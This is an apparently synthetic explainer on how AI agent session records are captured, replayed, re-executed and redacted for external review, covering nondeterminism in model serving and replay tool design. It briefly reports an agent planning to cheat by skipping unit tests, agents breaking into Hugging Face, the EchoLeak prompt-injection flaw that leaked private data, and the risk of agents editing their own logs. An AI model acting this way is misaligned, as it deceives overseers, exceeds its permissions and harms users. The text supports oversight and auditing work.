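# Replaying, comparing and redacting recorded AI agent sessions for external review

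## Recorded agent sessions and why outsiders review them

An AI agent is software in which a language model uses tools to work through a task. It might search files, run code, query a database or send a message, then use the result to continue. Companies use agents for many kinds of work, including writing software and answering customers. An organisation that runs an agent can save what passed between the model and its tools, and later give that record to an outsider, such as an auditor or a team investigating an accident. The outsider may want to run the recorded work again, or compare it with a second run to find where they differ. Before that, somebody usually has to remove customer names, passwords and trade secrets from the record. All of this is harder than with ordinary software because a language model can return different text for the same input.

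### The agent loop

A language model on its own takes in text and returns text. It needs an ordinary program around it, usually called the harness, to open a database or move money. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) call this program scaffolding in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*.

The harness builds a prompt from the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and a list of the available tools, and sends it to the model. The response is either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a short piece of structured text containing the name of a tool and a value for each of its arguments. If the response is a tool call, the harness runs the tool and adds the call and its result to the message history. It then sends the whole history back to the model, because the model usually keeps nothing from one response to the next. This repeats until the model returns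 a message with no tool call, or the harness reaches a limit on steps or cost.

Many models also write out a chain of thought before answering or calling a tool, which users often never see but reviewers value highly. Ezell and colleagues cite a test of one of OpenAI's agents in which the chain of thought contained an explicit plan to cheat by skipping the unit tests. They also caution that the written reasoning does not always match the process that produced the output, so reviewers can treat it as a lead to investigate but not as proof.

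Suppose an online shop has a support agent that can issue refunds. A customer reports a damaged parcel and asks for the money back. The session has five events.

| Event | Kind | What the harness sends | What comes back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model call | System prompt, tool list, the customer's message | A call to `lookup_order` with the customer's email address |
| 2 | Tool call | `lookup_order(email)` | Order 8841 for $42.00, with the customer's name, email and phone number, an API token and an internal hostname |
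| 3 | Model call | The history so far, including the lookup result | A call to `issue_refund` for order 8841 and $42.00 |
| 4 | Tool call | `issue_refund(order 8841, $42.00)` | A confirmation |
| 5 | Model call | The history so far, including the confirmation | A closing message to the customer |

The API token works like a password for another program, and the hostname identifies a machine on the shop's private network. The agent needed neither, but the lookup tool returned both because it returns everything stored with the order. This is a fairly common way for secrets to end up in logs.

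Each of the five events is a boundary, meaning a point where the harness receives something it cannot compute for itself. Checking the time is also a boundary. Between boundaries, another copy of the same program would do the same things given the same inputs, so saving what the harness receives at each boundary preserves much of the session.

### What a session record holds

A session is one agent run from the first instruction to the last output, including every model call, tool call and result in between. The session record is the data stored from that run, in the order it was captured. Records vary a lot in how detailed they are.

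The customer in the refund session sees only the complaint and the closing message. In *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models*, Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of record. An interaction log contains the prompts and responses visible at the model's interface. A runtime trace covers what happens behind it, including the tool calls with their arguments and results, and which configured items (such as instruction files or helper agents) the run actually used. They ask researchers to publish both because they consider neither sufficient alone.

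If event 4 had returned an error and the model had still written the same cheerful closing message, the conversation would read the same, but the customer would be $42.00 short. Ezell and colleagues give a similar case, in which a support agent normally looks up a customer's order history but gives generic advice whenever the lookup service limits its requests. Someone reading only the conversation would blame the generic advice on a poor model. Baltes and colleagues point out that paying users of commercial hosted agents may get only the conversation, because the provider doesn't disclose the sequence of tool calls.

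*AgentRewind* (2026), which describes a system for recovering long agent runs, gives a fairly typical layout for a fuller record. The system writes one line of data per model call or tool call. The line for a model call holds the messages sent, the model's settings, the tool definitions, the response and a count of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). The line for a tool call holds the tool's name, the arguments, the returned value and any error. The refund session would take five lines.

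Even five lines can repeat a lot of data. If each model call's line contains the full message history, the API token from event 2 appears again in the requests of events 3 and 5. An engineer who deletes it only from the lookup result leaves two copies behind. The customer's email address appears in even more places because it was also an argument of the tool call in event 1.

Real sessions are longer. *Validation-driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads* (2026) comes with a public release of 10,056 sessions from five models and five harnesses. They contain 241,674 model calls, or about 24 per session. An older collection that Baltes and colleagues mention has nearly the same average, with 2,822 model interactions across 120 runs of three software-engineering agents. In a session of that length, with the whole history in every request, the customer's first message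 would appear about 24 times.

Reconstructing an incident also requires more than a record of the calls. Ezell and colleagues want the exact model and system version, along with settings such as the temperature (which controls how random the choice of words is) and the random seed. They also want the version of each tool and its state before, during and after use, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Some of this information never passes through the agent. In their example, a browser agent's snapshots don't show that the user accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. When several agents work at once, the record also needs to include the order of events. *Repair or Resample?* (2026), which is about debugging such systems, stores the observed order separately from the calls, because the same workflow could validly have run in a different order.

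*LEDGER* (2026) describes a tool for auditing coding agents. The tool treats its lowest layer of data as preserved observations of the session and keeps any interpretation of the agent's reasoning out of that layer. It seems right to separate observation from interpretation when reading any session record. Event 4 is good evidence that the harness sent a refund request for $42.00, but the reason the model produced that request is open to interpretation, and two competent reviewers could disagree about it from the same record.

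### Who asks for records, and why

An external reviewer is a person or body that examines an agent's session records from outside the organisation that ran the agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) proposed using activity logs for audits, incident investigations and research before agents were in wide use. How much of a record reviewers need depends on what they are trying to find out.

Evaluators want to know what a system can and might do, so they treat a single session mostly as a sample of its behaviour. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined whether agents inside four AI companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start running without human knowledge or permission. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, had access to the models' raw chains of thought for this work.

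Auditors check whether a company's practice matches its commitments. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes four levels of assurance. An audit at the lowest level takes a few weeks and relies on access to the models and limited non-public information. An audit at the second level takes months, and the auditors also see samples of training and testing logs and interview staff about how they make decisions in practice. An auditor of the invented shop would check whether the agent ever paid out more than the shop's policy allows in a few hundred sampled sessions, and would care little about order 8841 itself.

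Incident investigators care about the particular case. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, METR set out what an investigation should establish. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that this includes the scope and character of the misbehaviour: which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards running, and how the agents' reasoning changed along the way. It also includes the root cause, which may lie in training and so outside any session record. METR's own inquiry, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), drew on about 1,300 transcripts to answer seven agreed questions.

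EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that Ezell and colleagues use as a case study, shows what investigators lose without records. A malicious email with hidden instructions could get the assistant to reveal private data. Public advisories describe the attack, but not whether the model failed to distinguish the hidden commands from the user's own request or recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway. A fix for one of these faults may do nothing for the other. To determine which occurred, Ezell and colleagues say, an investigator would need the email as the system took it in, the intermediate prompts, the outputs and the reasoning traces.

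Researchers also review sessions to check whether published findings hold up, and the field has a poor record on reproducibility. Baltes and colleagues cite a review of 85 papers from two software-engineering conferences in 2024. Eighteen of the papers used OpenAI models and supplied their materials. Only five of those sets were complete enough to run, and none fully reproduced the original results. Session records would have let readers check what the models returned at the time, though they would not have fixed all of these problems.

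The law has also begun to require outside audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers that build the largest AI models and have annual revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later. The law firm note *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) says that California and New York have comparable laws but do not require an audit. The auditor is entitled to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the job, though the Act does not name session records, and the developer may insist on review at its own premises and forbid copying.

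Whoever holds a record can protect its sensitive parts by bringing the reviewer in or by sending out a copy with those parts removed. Ezell and colleagues suggest a mixture, with redacted logs in the incident report and fuller logs for investigators who ask. That works only if the fuller logs still exist. When they wrote, in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers the option of having nothing stored unless the law required it.

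### What happened and what tends to happen

This work often involves four operations. Replay means rerunning the harness with responses to its external calls taken from the session record. Re-execution means rerunning the agent with live model calls and live or simulated tools. Comparison means matching the steps of two sessions and looking for differences that matter. Redaction means removing or replacing content in a copy of a session record before sharing it.

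Replay is easy to confuse with re-execution because both can be described as running the session again. In a replay of the refund session, the harness builds its first prompt and receives the response stored for event 1. It then requests the order lookup and receives the stored result. The harness doesn't contact the model's provider or run any tools, so the customer does not receive a second $42.00. Every replay shows the same refund. A reviewer can therefore use replay to check what happened in the session, such as whether the harness checked for a manager's approval before event 4, but not to find out how often the agent refunds the wrong order.

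To estimate how often an agent makes a mistake, the reviewer has to re-execute the session, with a simulated shop in place of the real one so that no money moves. The outputs will vary, partly because the model picks its words with some randomness and partly because of the hardware. If the agent refunds the wrong order in 6 of 200 runs from the same customer message, the reviewer can estimate a 3% rate of wrong refunds for this model in this harness with this prompt. However, none of these runs is the original session. If the agent had refunded the wrong order in the original, 200 correct re-executions would suggest that the mistake was rare, but they wouldn't change the fact that it happened.

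METR's list of what investigators need includes both complete transcripts and permission to run the same models in similar situations. Investigators use the transcripts to work out what the agents did. They need the new runs to find out whether an agent would have gone further in different circumstances, which no transcript can settle. Baltes and colleagues compare session records to interview transcripts. A person asked the same question two months later may well answer differently, but the first transcript is still an accurate account of the first interview. Re-executing a session is somewhat less reliable than repeating an interview, because the interviewer can at least be sure of meeting the same person. They also warn in the same guidelines that commercial models change in ways their version names do not reveal, so a reviewer who re-executes the refund session next spring may be testing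 a different model from the one that paid out the $42.00.

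## Why running the same session again gives a different result

Suppose the shop reruns the refund session the same afternoon, with the same customer message, the same prompts and a simulated order database. The agent may issue the refund as before, or it may first ask the customer for a photo of the damage. The best-known cause of such differences is the model's random choice of words, which an operator can often switch off with one setting. Even then, the arithmetic, the hardware, the tools or the provider's updates can change the output.

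### Sampling, temperature and seeds

A language model produces text one token at a time. At each position it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software converts the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. A token with score z gets a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where T is the temperature. If only two tokens were possible, with scores of 2 and 1, the higher-scoring one would come up 73% of the time at temperature 1 and 88% at 0.5. At temperature 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software always takes the highest-scoring token, a method called greedy decoding that involves no randomness.

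A developer who wants some variety can keep the temperature above 0 and fix the seed instead. The "random" draws come from a formula that produces the same sequence of numbers whenever it starts from the same seed. On a busy server a fixed seed may not be enough, because the usual sampling routine handles many customers' requests together and doesn't reliably give a request the same draws when it is rerun. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, an open-source program for serving models, fixes this by computing the random numbers for each request from that request's own seed. The same scores and the same seed then always give the same token.

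Greedy decoding and fixed seeds both rely on the model computing the same scores each time. Often it doesn't.

### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating point, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) illustrates the resulting loss of precision with a format that keeps three digits. Adding 1230 and 23.4 should give 1253.4, but the format stores 1250 and loses the remaining 3.4.

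The order in which a computer adds numbers affects what it loses to rounding. For example, (0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20 gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to change 1e20, which is a 1 followed by twenty zeros. But 0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20) gives 0.1, because the two huge numbers cancel first. The lab also added the same eight numbers, whose exact total is zero, in 10,000 shuffled orders and got 102 different totals.

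Those totals were all tiny, and the errors in a model's scores are usually small too, but they can change which token the model picks when two are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from two greedy runs on the same question. In one run, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" got 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the two answers continued with different words.

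### How other customers' requests change the output

Rounding alone doesn't explain why two runs differ, since a computer that always added in the same order would always make the same errors. Some of the small programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), known as kernels, add results in whatever order the GPU's many cores finish, but the kernels that compute a model's scores normally don't. Yuan and colleagues give roughly the common explanation that runs differ because of this finishing order, and Thinking Machines Lab quotes their sentence to disagree with it. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, every result was identical to the last bit. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) agree in *LLM-42* that the kernels that compute a model's scores don't normally add in order of arrival. The lab's explanation is better supported for an ordinary server, but Yuan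 and colleagues' measurements are valid under either explanation because they compared different machines and settings.

The lab traces the variation to batching, in which a server handles requests from many customers together because this is much faster than handling them one by one.

1. The shop's request arrives, and the server puts it in a batch with whatever else is waiting.
2. To score the next token, the model has to add up thousands of products, many times over.
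3. If the batch is large, there is enough work for each core to compute whole sums by itself. If the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the kernel splits each sum into parts, gives the parts to different cores and adds the partial totals at the end.
4. The split sum groups the numbers differently, so it rounds differently.
5. The last digits of the scores change. If two tokens are nearly tied, the other one may now win.
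6. The model writes every later token on the basis of the changed one.

The refund request may therefore get one answer at three in the morning and another at noon. Only the amount of work from other customers affects the answer, and none of the content of their requests leaks into it. The lab demonstrated this by multiplying a single row of numbers by a matrix, first alone and then as one of 2,048 rows. The two answers for that row differed by up to 1,669, in sums of 4,096 products that could each be as large as a million. Each calculation gave the same answer every time the lab repeated it. Someone who knew everything the server was processing could therefore reproduce its answer, but a customer can neither see nor control the other requests.

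Agents add a further complication because they resend a growing history with every model call. Servers often cache intermediate results for text they have already processed, and the order in which they add numbers can depend on how much of the history is cached. At event 3 of the refund session, the server might still have its results from event 1, while in a re-execution it might have to process the whole history again.

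### Making a server batch-invariant

Batch invariance means that a model's output for one request does not depend on which other requests are processed with it. To achieve it, Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three kinds of operation that add up long lists of numbers: normalisation (which rescales values), matrix multiplication and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens). For the first two, the simplest fix is to add the numbers the same way for every batch size, even though this sometimes leaves some cores idle.

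Attention is harder, because with a long history the kernel has to split the sum to be reasonably fast. The usual method divides the history evenly into a number of parts that depends on how busy the server is, so 1,000 tokens might become four parts of 250, or two parts of 500 on a busier server. The lab used a fixed part size instead. A history of 1,000 tokens always becomes three parts of 256 and one of 232, whatever else the server is doing, so the additions are grouped the same way each time.

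The lab then tested the whole system on Qwen3-235B, a large model with published weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). It asked for 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" at temperature 0, each 1,000 tokens long. With the ordinary kernels, it got 80 distinct completions. The most common appeared 78 times, so two runs picked at random would have matched less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, they started to differ, with 992 giving Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With the batch-invariant kernels, all 1,000 completions were the same.

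This is strong evidence for the lab's explanation, though it comes from one prompt and one model. The fix slows generation. In a separate test with the much smaller Qwen3-8B on one GPU, 1,000 short completions took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel.

LMSYS built the same approach into SGLang and reduced the average slowdown to about 34%, with most workloads between 25% and 45%. In its tests, also on Qwen3-8B, 50 trials of a prompt produced as many as 18 distinct outputs in normal mode, while every test in deterministic mode produced only one. LMSYS still recommended deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility.

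Average slowdown figures don't show that deterministic mode can also slow requests that don't need repeatable answers. Gond and colleagues ran eleven requests at once on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, with only one needing a repeatable answer. SGLang produced 931 tokens a second in its normal mode. In deterministic mode it produced 415, because all eleven requests had to use the slower kernels.

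Their alternative, LLM-42, reached 911 tokens a second on the same task. The server generates tokens the fast way, then checks them in groups of a fixed size. The check always gives the same result because the kernels add numbers in the same order whenever the input has the same shape. If the check produces a different token, the server discards the original and everything after it, then continues from the checked token. It also replaces the cached intermediate results with those from the check, since small errors in the cache could otherwise change a later token. The server does this extra work only for requests that ask for repeatability.

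Disagreements were fairly rare. When all 4,096 requests in a workload needed repeatable answers, the server recomputed about 11% of its tokens in the worst case and under 3% in the others. Gond and colleagues list safety audits among the uses that need exact repeatability, and a provider could in principle turn on repeatable answers only for an auditor's requests. Their results come from one fairly small model, so the overhead for the large models behind most commercial agents remains uncertain.

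### Hardware and precision

Batch invariance keeps the order of addition fixed on one kind of machine. A different GPU may add in a different order, and a model running across several GPUs has to combine partial sums from each.

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this matters by running four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on mathematics and programming problems with greedy decoding. They ran each model in twelve set-ups, combining two types of GPU, either two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They tested every set-up in three number formats. BF16, which is common in practice, stores 7 bits of a number's fractional part, while FP16 stores 10 and FP32 stores 23.

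One reasoning model, tested on the MATH500 mathematics problems, gave differing answers across the twelve set-ups on more than 90% of the problems in BF16 but only 2.2% in FP32. In FP32, the differences also tended to appear later in the text, where they are less likely to affect the final answer.

On AIME'24, a harder mathematics test, the same model's accuracy in BF16 had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the set-ups. This figure needs some care because the test has only 30 problems, so a single answer moves the score by more than 3 points. On MATH500, the standard deviation was about 1 point. The text of the answers varied much more than the scores did, which makes a particular session harder to reproduce.

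Results seem to vary more when outputs are longer. On AIME'24 in BF16, the standard deviation of answer length was around 9,000 tokens for the two reasoning models and 100 to 200 for the other two. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the reasoning models could write up to 32,768 tokens and the others only 2,048, but agents with long chains of thought are more like the reasoning models.

FP32 roughly doubles both memory use and running time compared with BF16. Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise, LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits just before each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32 and kept the share of differing answers below 3.4%. Higher precision makes flips rarer but doesn't rule them out. Batch invariance completely removes one cause of flips, but differences caused by hardware remain.

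### Tools that read a changing world

Even a perfectly repeatable model would produce a different session if its tools returned different results. Suppose the shop re-executes the refund session against its real order database. The lookup now shows that order 8841 has already been refunded, so a sensible agent refuses to refund it again.

Less obvious changes can have the same effect. Many harnesses put today's date in the system prompt. A payment service may return a new confirmation number for every transaction, and a web search may return the same results as yesterday in a different order. These differences wouldn't change a person's decision about a damaged parcel, but they change the tokens the model receives, and therefore the scores. A slow tool can also change the result if the harness times out after ten seconds and passes an error to the model.

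The organisation that runs the agent can control most of this by restoring the database to its earlier state, fixing the clock and saving copies of web pages. An outsider can do so only if the session record includes that state. The alternative is to give the agent the recorded tool results instead of live ones, which works as long as the agent makes the same calls.

### What serving software and model providers promise

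Anyone who runs an open-weight model (one whose weights are public) can choose the serving software, and vLLM is a widely used open-source option. Its guide, *Reproducibility*, states that vLLM does not guarantee repeatable results by default, for the sake of speed. A server that answers live requests can produce repeatable results only with batch invariance turned on, and only on the same hardware and the same version of vLLM. An earlier edition of the guide ruled out repeatable results for live servers altogether, because the timing of requests was almost impossible to control.

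vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still labels the feature a beta. It covers a range of NVIDIA, AMD and Intel processors and lists the models on which the developers have verified it, including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. SGLang's version is also off by default, according to SGLang's *Deterministic Inference*, and works with three attention kernels. With it on, requests are repeatable even at temperatures above 0.

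These features may not work on every model or machine. Yang, In and Zhang (2025), in *Batch-invariance*, tried vLLM's first implementation and found that none of the small models they tested was batch-invariant on their machines, though they did not test the model for which its developers claimed success. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, by monishver11, describes a later case in which an automatic test of vLLM compared two ways of generating the same greedy output. With batch invariance on, the test passed on most hardware but failed occasionally on one type of GPU. A reviewer who plans to rely on exact repeats should first send the same prompt many times under varying load and count the distinct outputs.

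Companies that sell access to models over the internet promise much less. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* describes Chat Completions outputs as non-deterministic by default and offers "(mostly) deterministic" ones to customers who fix the seed and every other setting. Each response also carries a `system_fingerprint`, a code for the OpenAI configuration that produced it. The fingerprint is worth saving in a session record because it lets a reviewer tell whether a re-execution ran on a different configuration. However, OpenAI (2023) warned when it introduced the feature that responses could occasionally differ even when the fingerprint and every setting matched.

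Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure service, likewise calls the seed a best effort and adds that longer outputs are generally less repeatable. OpenAI may also be phasing out the seed. A customer in the OpenAI forum thread *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* reports that OpenAI has deprecated it in Chat Completions and doesn't offer it in its Responses interface, but OpenAI still recommends the seed in its own guide.

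Anthropic warns in its developer documentation that results "will not be fully deterministic" even at a temperature of 0. Some newer models no longer have this setting. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies, notes that Claude Opus 4.7 does not accept a temperature and that OpenRouter silently ignores any value a customer sends. A reviewer could therefore set the temperature to 0, get a normal response and wrongly believe that the model had chosen the most likely token at each step.

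Hosted models also change while customers are using them. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, text from three existing models, including Claude Opus 4.7, carries a watermark from 3 November 2026. Text watermarks usually work by slightly changing which words the model chooses. If this one does too, sessions run under the same model name will produce somewhat different text before and after that date. Anthropic announced this change, but Baltes and colleagues warn about changes that are made silently.

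Removing a customer's name from an early message in a recorded session may cause an error when someone asks Claude Opus 5.5 to continue the session. Anthropic's *What’s new in Claude Opus 5.5* explains that the company's interface checks whether anything before a block of the model's reasoning has changed since the model wrote that block.

In the extreme case, the provider withdraws a model, and the provider's customers can no longer re-execute any session that used it, however complete their records are. An open-weight model can still be run as long as somebody keeps a copy of the weights and suitable hardware.

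### How small differences grow over a session

An agent makes many model calls, and two runs can diverge at any of them. Suppose each call repeats its original action with the same probability p, independently of the other calls. The probability that all n calls match is then pⁿ. The values of p below are only illustrative. The refund session has three model calls, and the public collection of 10,056 sessions averages about 24 per session.

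| Model calls | All match if p = 0.99 | All match if p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.97 | 0.86 |
| 24 | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.13 | less than 0.0001 |

Even a model that repeats its action 95 times out of 100 has about a 92% chance of doing something different at least once over fifty calls, assuming the calls are independent.

In practice, some calls are more likely to match than others. Some leave the model almost no choice, such as looking up an order when the customer has just given an email address. Others are close decisions, such as whether to ask for a photograph. If 49 calls are certain to match and one has a 50% chance, the average is still 0.99, but the whole session matches only half the time, instead of the 61% expected if every call had a 0.99 chance. Calls can also fail to match together. For example, if the provider has updated the model since the original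 run, many calls may become less likely to match.

The calculation concerns actions, which vary less between runs than exact wording does. Two runs may phrase the closing message differently and still refund the same $42.00. But wording can affect later actions, because the harness adds everything the model writes to the history for the next call.

Gond and colleagues measured how soon the wording of repeated runs diverges. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then ran them again on a server receiving six requests a second, with every output fixed at 512 tokens. The two versions commonly matched for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost no further matching stretch. Comparing token by token overstates the change in meaning, because a single added word shifts every later token by one place and makes them all count as different. The position of the first difference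 is therefore more useful to a reviewer than the number of differences after it.

### Who can repeat a session exactly

If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own GPUs, it can make the whole refund session repeatable by keeping the weights, software version and hardware the same, turning on deterministic mode, and restoring the order database before each run. At the speeds LMSYS measured, a job that normally takes an hour would take about an hour and twenty minutes.

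The shop also has to have used deterministic mode from the start. If it turned that mode on only after the customer complained, the re-executions will all match each other but may differ from the original session. The original scores depended on how busy the server was that afternoon, and the shop probably has no record of that.

Exact repeatability does little to help estimate how often an agent makes mistakes, because 200 identical runs contain no more information than one. Changing the seed between runs can produce different responses that are still reproducible. SGLang, for example, lets a user send the same prompt with a list of different seeds, and anyone with the same set-up can reproduce each response.

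If the shop uses a hosted model, neither it nor its reviewer can do any of this, because the provider controls the kernels, the hardware and the updates. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic promises identical outputs. The shop can still remove some of the variation by freezing its tools and fixing the settings it has access to. An outside reviewer with only the session record has even less control and can't count on getting the same response from the model again, so the record is the only exact copy of what the model returned.

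## Recording a session and replaying it from the record

The shop can save the model's answers and feed them back to the harness, since it can't make the model repeat them on demand. Programmers have debugged ordinary software this way for years, and most replay tools for agents borrow the method.

### How record-and-replay debuggers work

Programmers at Mozilla built a free debugger called rr to catch test failures that appeared on one run and vanished on the next. In *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability*, O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues (2017) observe that a processor mostly does the same thing whenever it runs the same instructions from the same starting state. rr therefore only needs to log what enters the program from outside, mainly the results of system calls (requests to the operating system, such as reading a file) and the exact moments when the system interrupted the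 program.

During a replay, rr runs the program again. When the program tries to read a file, rr skips the read and writes the recorded bytes into the program's memory. The program recomputes everything else. Logging so little keeps the slowdown during recording below a factor of two for programs that do little in parallel.

The log has to be complete. *To Catch a Failure*, by O'Callahan, Huey and colleagues, describes record and replay as "all or nothing", because a program that gets one wrong input soon ends up in a very different state. rr counts the branches the program has executed so that it can deliver each interruption at the right point. A bug in another company's virtualisation software once added one event to that count, which broke rr, and the developers took about a year to find the bug.

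A harness has far fewer boundaries than a browser. The refund session has five, or six if the harness also checks the date. Missing one can still ruin the replay.

### What the record has to contain

*Repair or Resample?* gives four conditions for a reliable replay:

- The task, code, configuration and starting state are the same as before.
- The harness always does the same thing when it has the same state and inputs.
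- The record includes every model response, tool result, outside input and scheduling decision that affects the state.
- The replay checks the position and content of each request before it returns a recorded answer.

The model itself doesn't have to be repeatable. For the refund session, the conditions come to roughly this list.

| What to save | In the refund session | If it is missing |
|---|---|---|
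| Exact model requests and responses | The full text of events 1, 3 and 5 | The replay has nothing to match or return |
| Model version and settings | A dated model name, the temperature, the token limit | The replay may still run, but nobody can tell which model wrote the responses |
| Tool arguments and results | The email address, the order, the amount, the confirmation | The harness has to call the real tool or stop |
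| Clock reads | The date in the system prompt | The prompt changes and no longer matches |
| Random draws | A random ID that the harness attaches to the refund | The tool call no longer matches |
| Starting files and code | The system prompt, the refund policy, the harness version | The harness builds different prompts |
| Order of simultaneous events | Which of two lookups returned first, if the agent made both at once | The history lists the results in a different order |

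Some of these are easy to save incompletely. OpenAI accepts both "gpt-5.5" and "gpt-5.5-2026-04-23" as model names, but only the dated name identifies a particular version. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) recommends saving both the settings the user asked for and the settings the harness sent. Even that doesn't show whether the provider used them. For example, OpenRouter ignores the temperature for some models. The paper also lists the parser (the code that extracts a tool call from the model's text) and the rule for when the agent stops.

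To replay a session from partway through, the tool needs both the random seed and the number of random draws the program had already made. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) credits earlier work by Pakhomov and Nijkamp with showing that records can omit the number of draws.

Real recorders still leave gaps. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) tested a recorder on ten scenarios. The recorder captured every expected model call and every expected call to tools connected through MCP, a common standard for linking agents to tools. But it captured only about 65% of all the kinds of evidence the scenarios were supposed to produce, because it didn't yet cover some categories of event.

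### Recording inside the harness or on the network

A developer who records inside the harness wraps the functions that cross a boundary. OGX's *Record-Replay System* describes how this toolkit for AI applications replaces the functions that contact a model with versions that save each request and response. If the model streams its answer in pieces, OGX waits for the whole answer and saves it before passing the pieces on. A developer can wrap the clock, the random-number generator and local tools in much the same way.

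The weakness of this approach is that somebody has to remember every boundary. If the shop adds a fraud check that contacts another model through a different library, the recorder will miss those calls until someone wraps that library too. It may also miss retries, because many client libraries automatically repeat a failed request and return only the final result to the harness.

The alternative is a network proxy, a separate program that passes on the harness's traffic and keeps a copy. Docker's *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* (2026) describes a proxy that saves requests and responses in a readable file called a cassette. A proxy can work with a harness written in any programming language and capture each retry separately. Most of this traffic is encrypted, so the harness has to accept the proxy's security certificate. Some programs reject the certificate or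 bypass the proxy.

A proxy can't record anything that stays inside the machine, such as a clock read, a random draw, a local file or a tool that runs as part of the harness. In the refund session, it would capture the three model calls, but the lookup and the refund only if those tools also sent their requests through it. If `issue_refund` reached the payment system some other way, a replay might send the customer another $42.00, because the proxy couldn't intercept the request. A reviewer should therefore run replays on a machine with no outside network access and no working payment credentials.

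Proxies also record passwords. Docker's tool removes the headers that carry the customer's API key before it saves the cassette, and Docker calls the result safe to commit to version control. But removing headers wouldn't remove the API token from event 2 of the refund session, because that token is in the body of the messages.

The choice of method matters more when investigators suspect the agent itself. O'Callahan and colleagues assume that the programs they record won't try to interfere with the recording. An agent that can run commands on the harness's machine may be able to edit a log stored there, so a log kept by a proxy on a separate machine seems safer. A cautious organisation could use both methods and investigate any call that appears in only one log.

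### What customers of a hosted model can't record

Neither method captures what happens on the provider's servers. The largest omission is usually the model's reasoning. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* explains that users see only a summary of the reasoning tokens. The harness receives an identifier, a summary and, on request, an encrypted copy of the reasoning, according to the forum thread *How to use reasoning.encrypted_content with store=False (stateless)*.

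The harness can send the encrypted copy back with its next request so that the model can continue from it, but neither the shop nor its reviewer can read it. The copy is enough for a replay, which only has to return the same bytes. A reviewer can't use it to find out why the agent approved the refund. Anyone who runs the open-weight gpt-oss can save its raw chain of thought, but OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* confirms that the company's hosted models don't offer theirs.

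Some providers also run tools, such as web search, on their own servers. The search then happens inside a single model call, and the record contains only what the provider includes in the response. The replay still works because the harness never ran the search. But if the response omits the pages the model read, a reviewer can't tell whether the model quoted them correctly.

A provider may change the prompt after it arrives, for example by shortening a long history. *Deterministic LLM replay (hermetic by default)*, the guide to Bernstein, a program that coordinates agents, warns that replay assumes the model read exactly what the harness sent. Bernstein logs these changes when the provider reports them. If it can't observe a provider's changes, it adds a note to the log so that nobody mistakes an empty list of changes for proof that the provider made none.

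### The replay procedure

A replay tool must find the recorded answer to each request. Many tools look it up using a hash of the request, a short value that almost certainly changes if any character of the request changes. The steps below are a simplified version of what working tools do.

```
# Before the replay: index the session record
for each event in the record, in order:
    key = hash(event.kind, event.request)
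    add event.answer to the end of answers[key]

# During the replay: the harness reaches a boundary
function serve(kind, request):
    key = hash(kind, request)
    used[key] = used[key] + 1        # every count starts at 0
    k = used[key]
    if answers[key] has fewer than k entries:
        stop and report a miss
    return entry k of answers[key]

# After the harness finishes
list any recorded answers that the harness never requested
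```

The tool's developers have to choose which parts of a request go into its key. In *The Log is the Agent* (2026), the key for a model call covers the system and user messages, the model's name, the tool definitions and the required output format, while the key for a tool call covers the tool's name and arguments. Bernstein's key for a model call includes the provider, the temperature and the token limit, so a prompt recorded at temperature 0.7 doesn't match the same prompt at 0.

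The count k handles repeated requests. Suppose the harness queries the payment system twice to check whether a refund has gone through, and the responses are "pending" and then "complete". A tool that stored only "pending" would return it every time, and the harness might keep querying forever. Bernstein returns the recorded responses in order and treats a third request as a miss, because the original session had only two.

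Here is the procedure applied to the refund session.

1. The harness builds its first prompt from the system prompt, the tool list and the customer's message. The replay tool finds the key and returns the recorded call to `lookup_order`.
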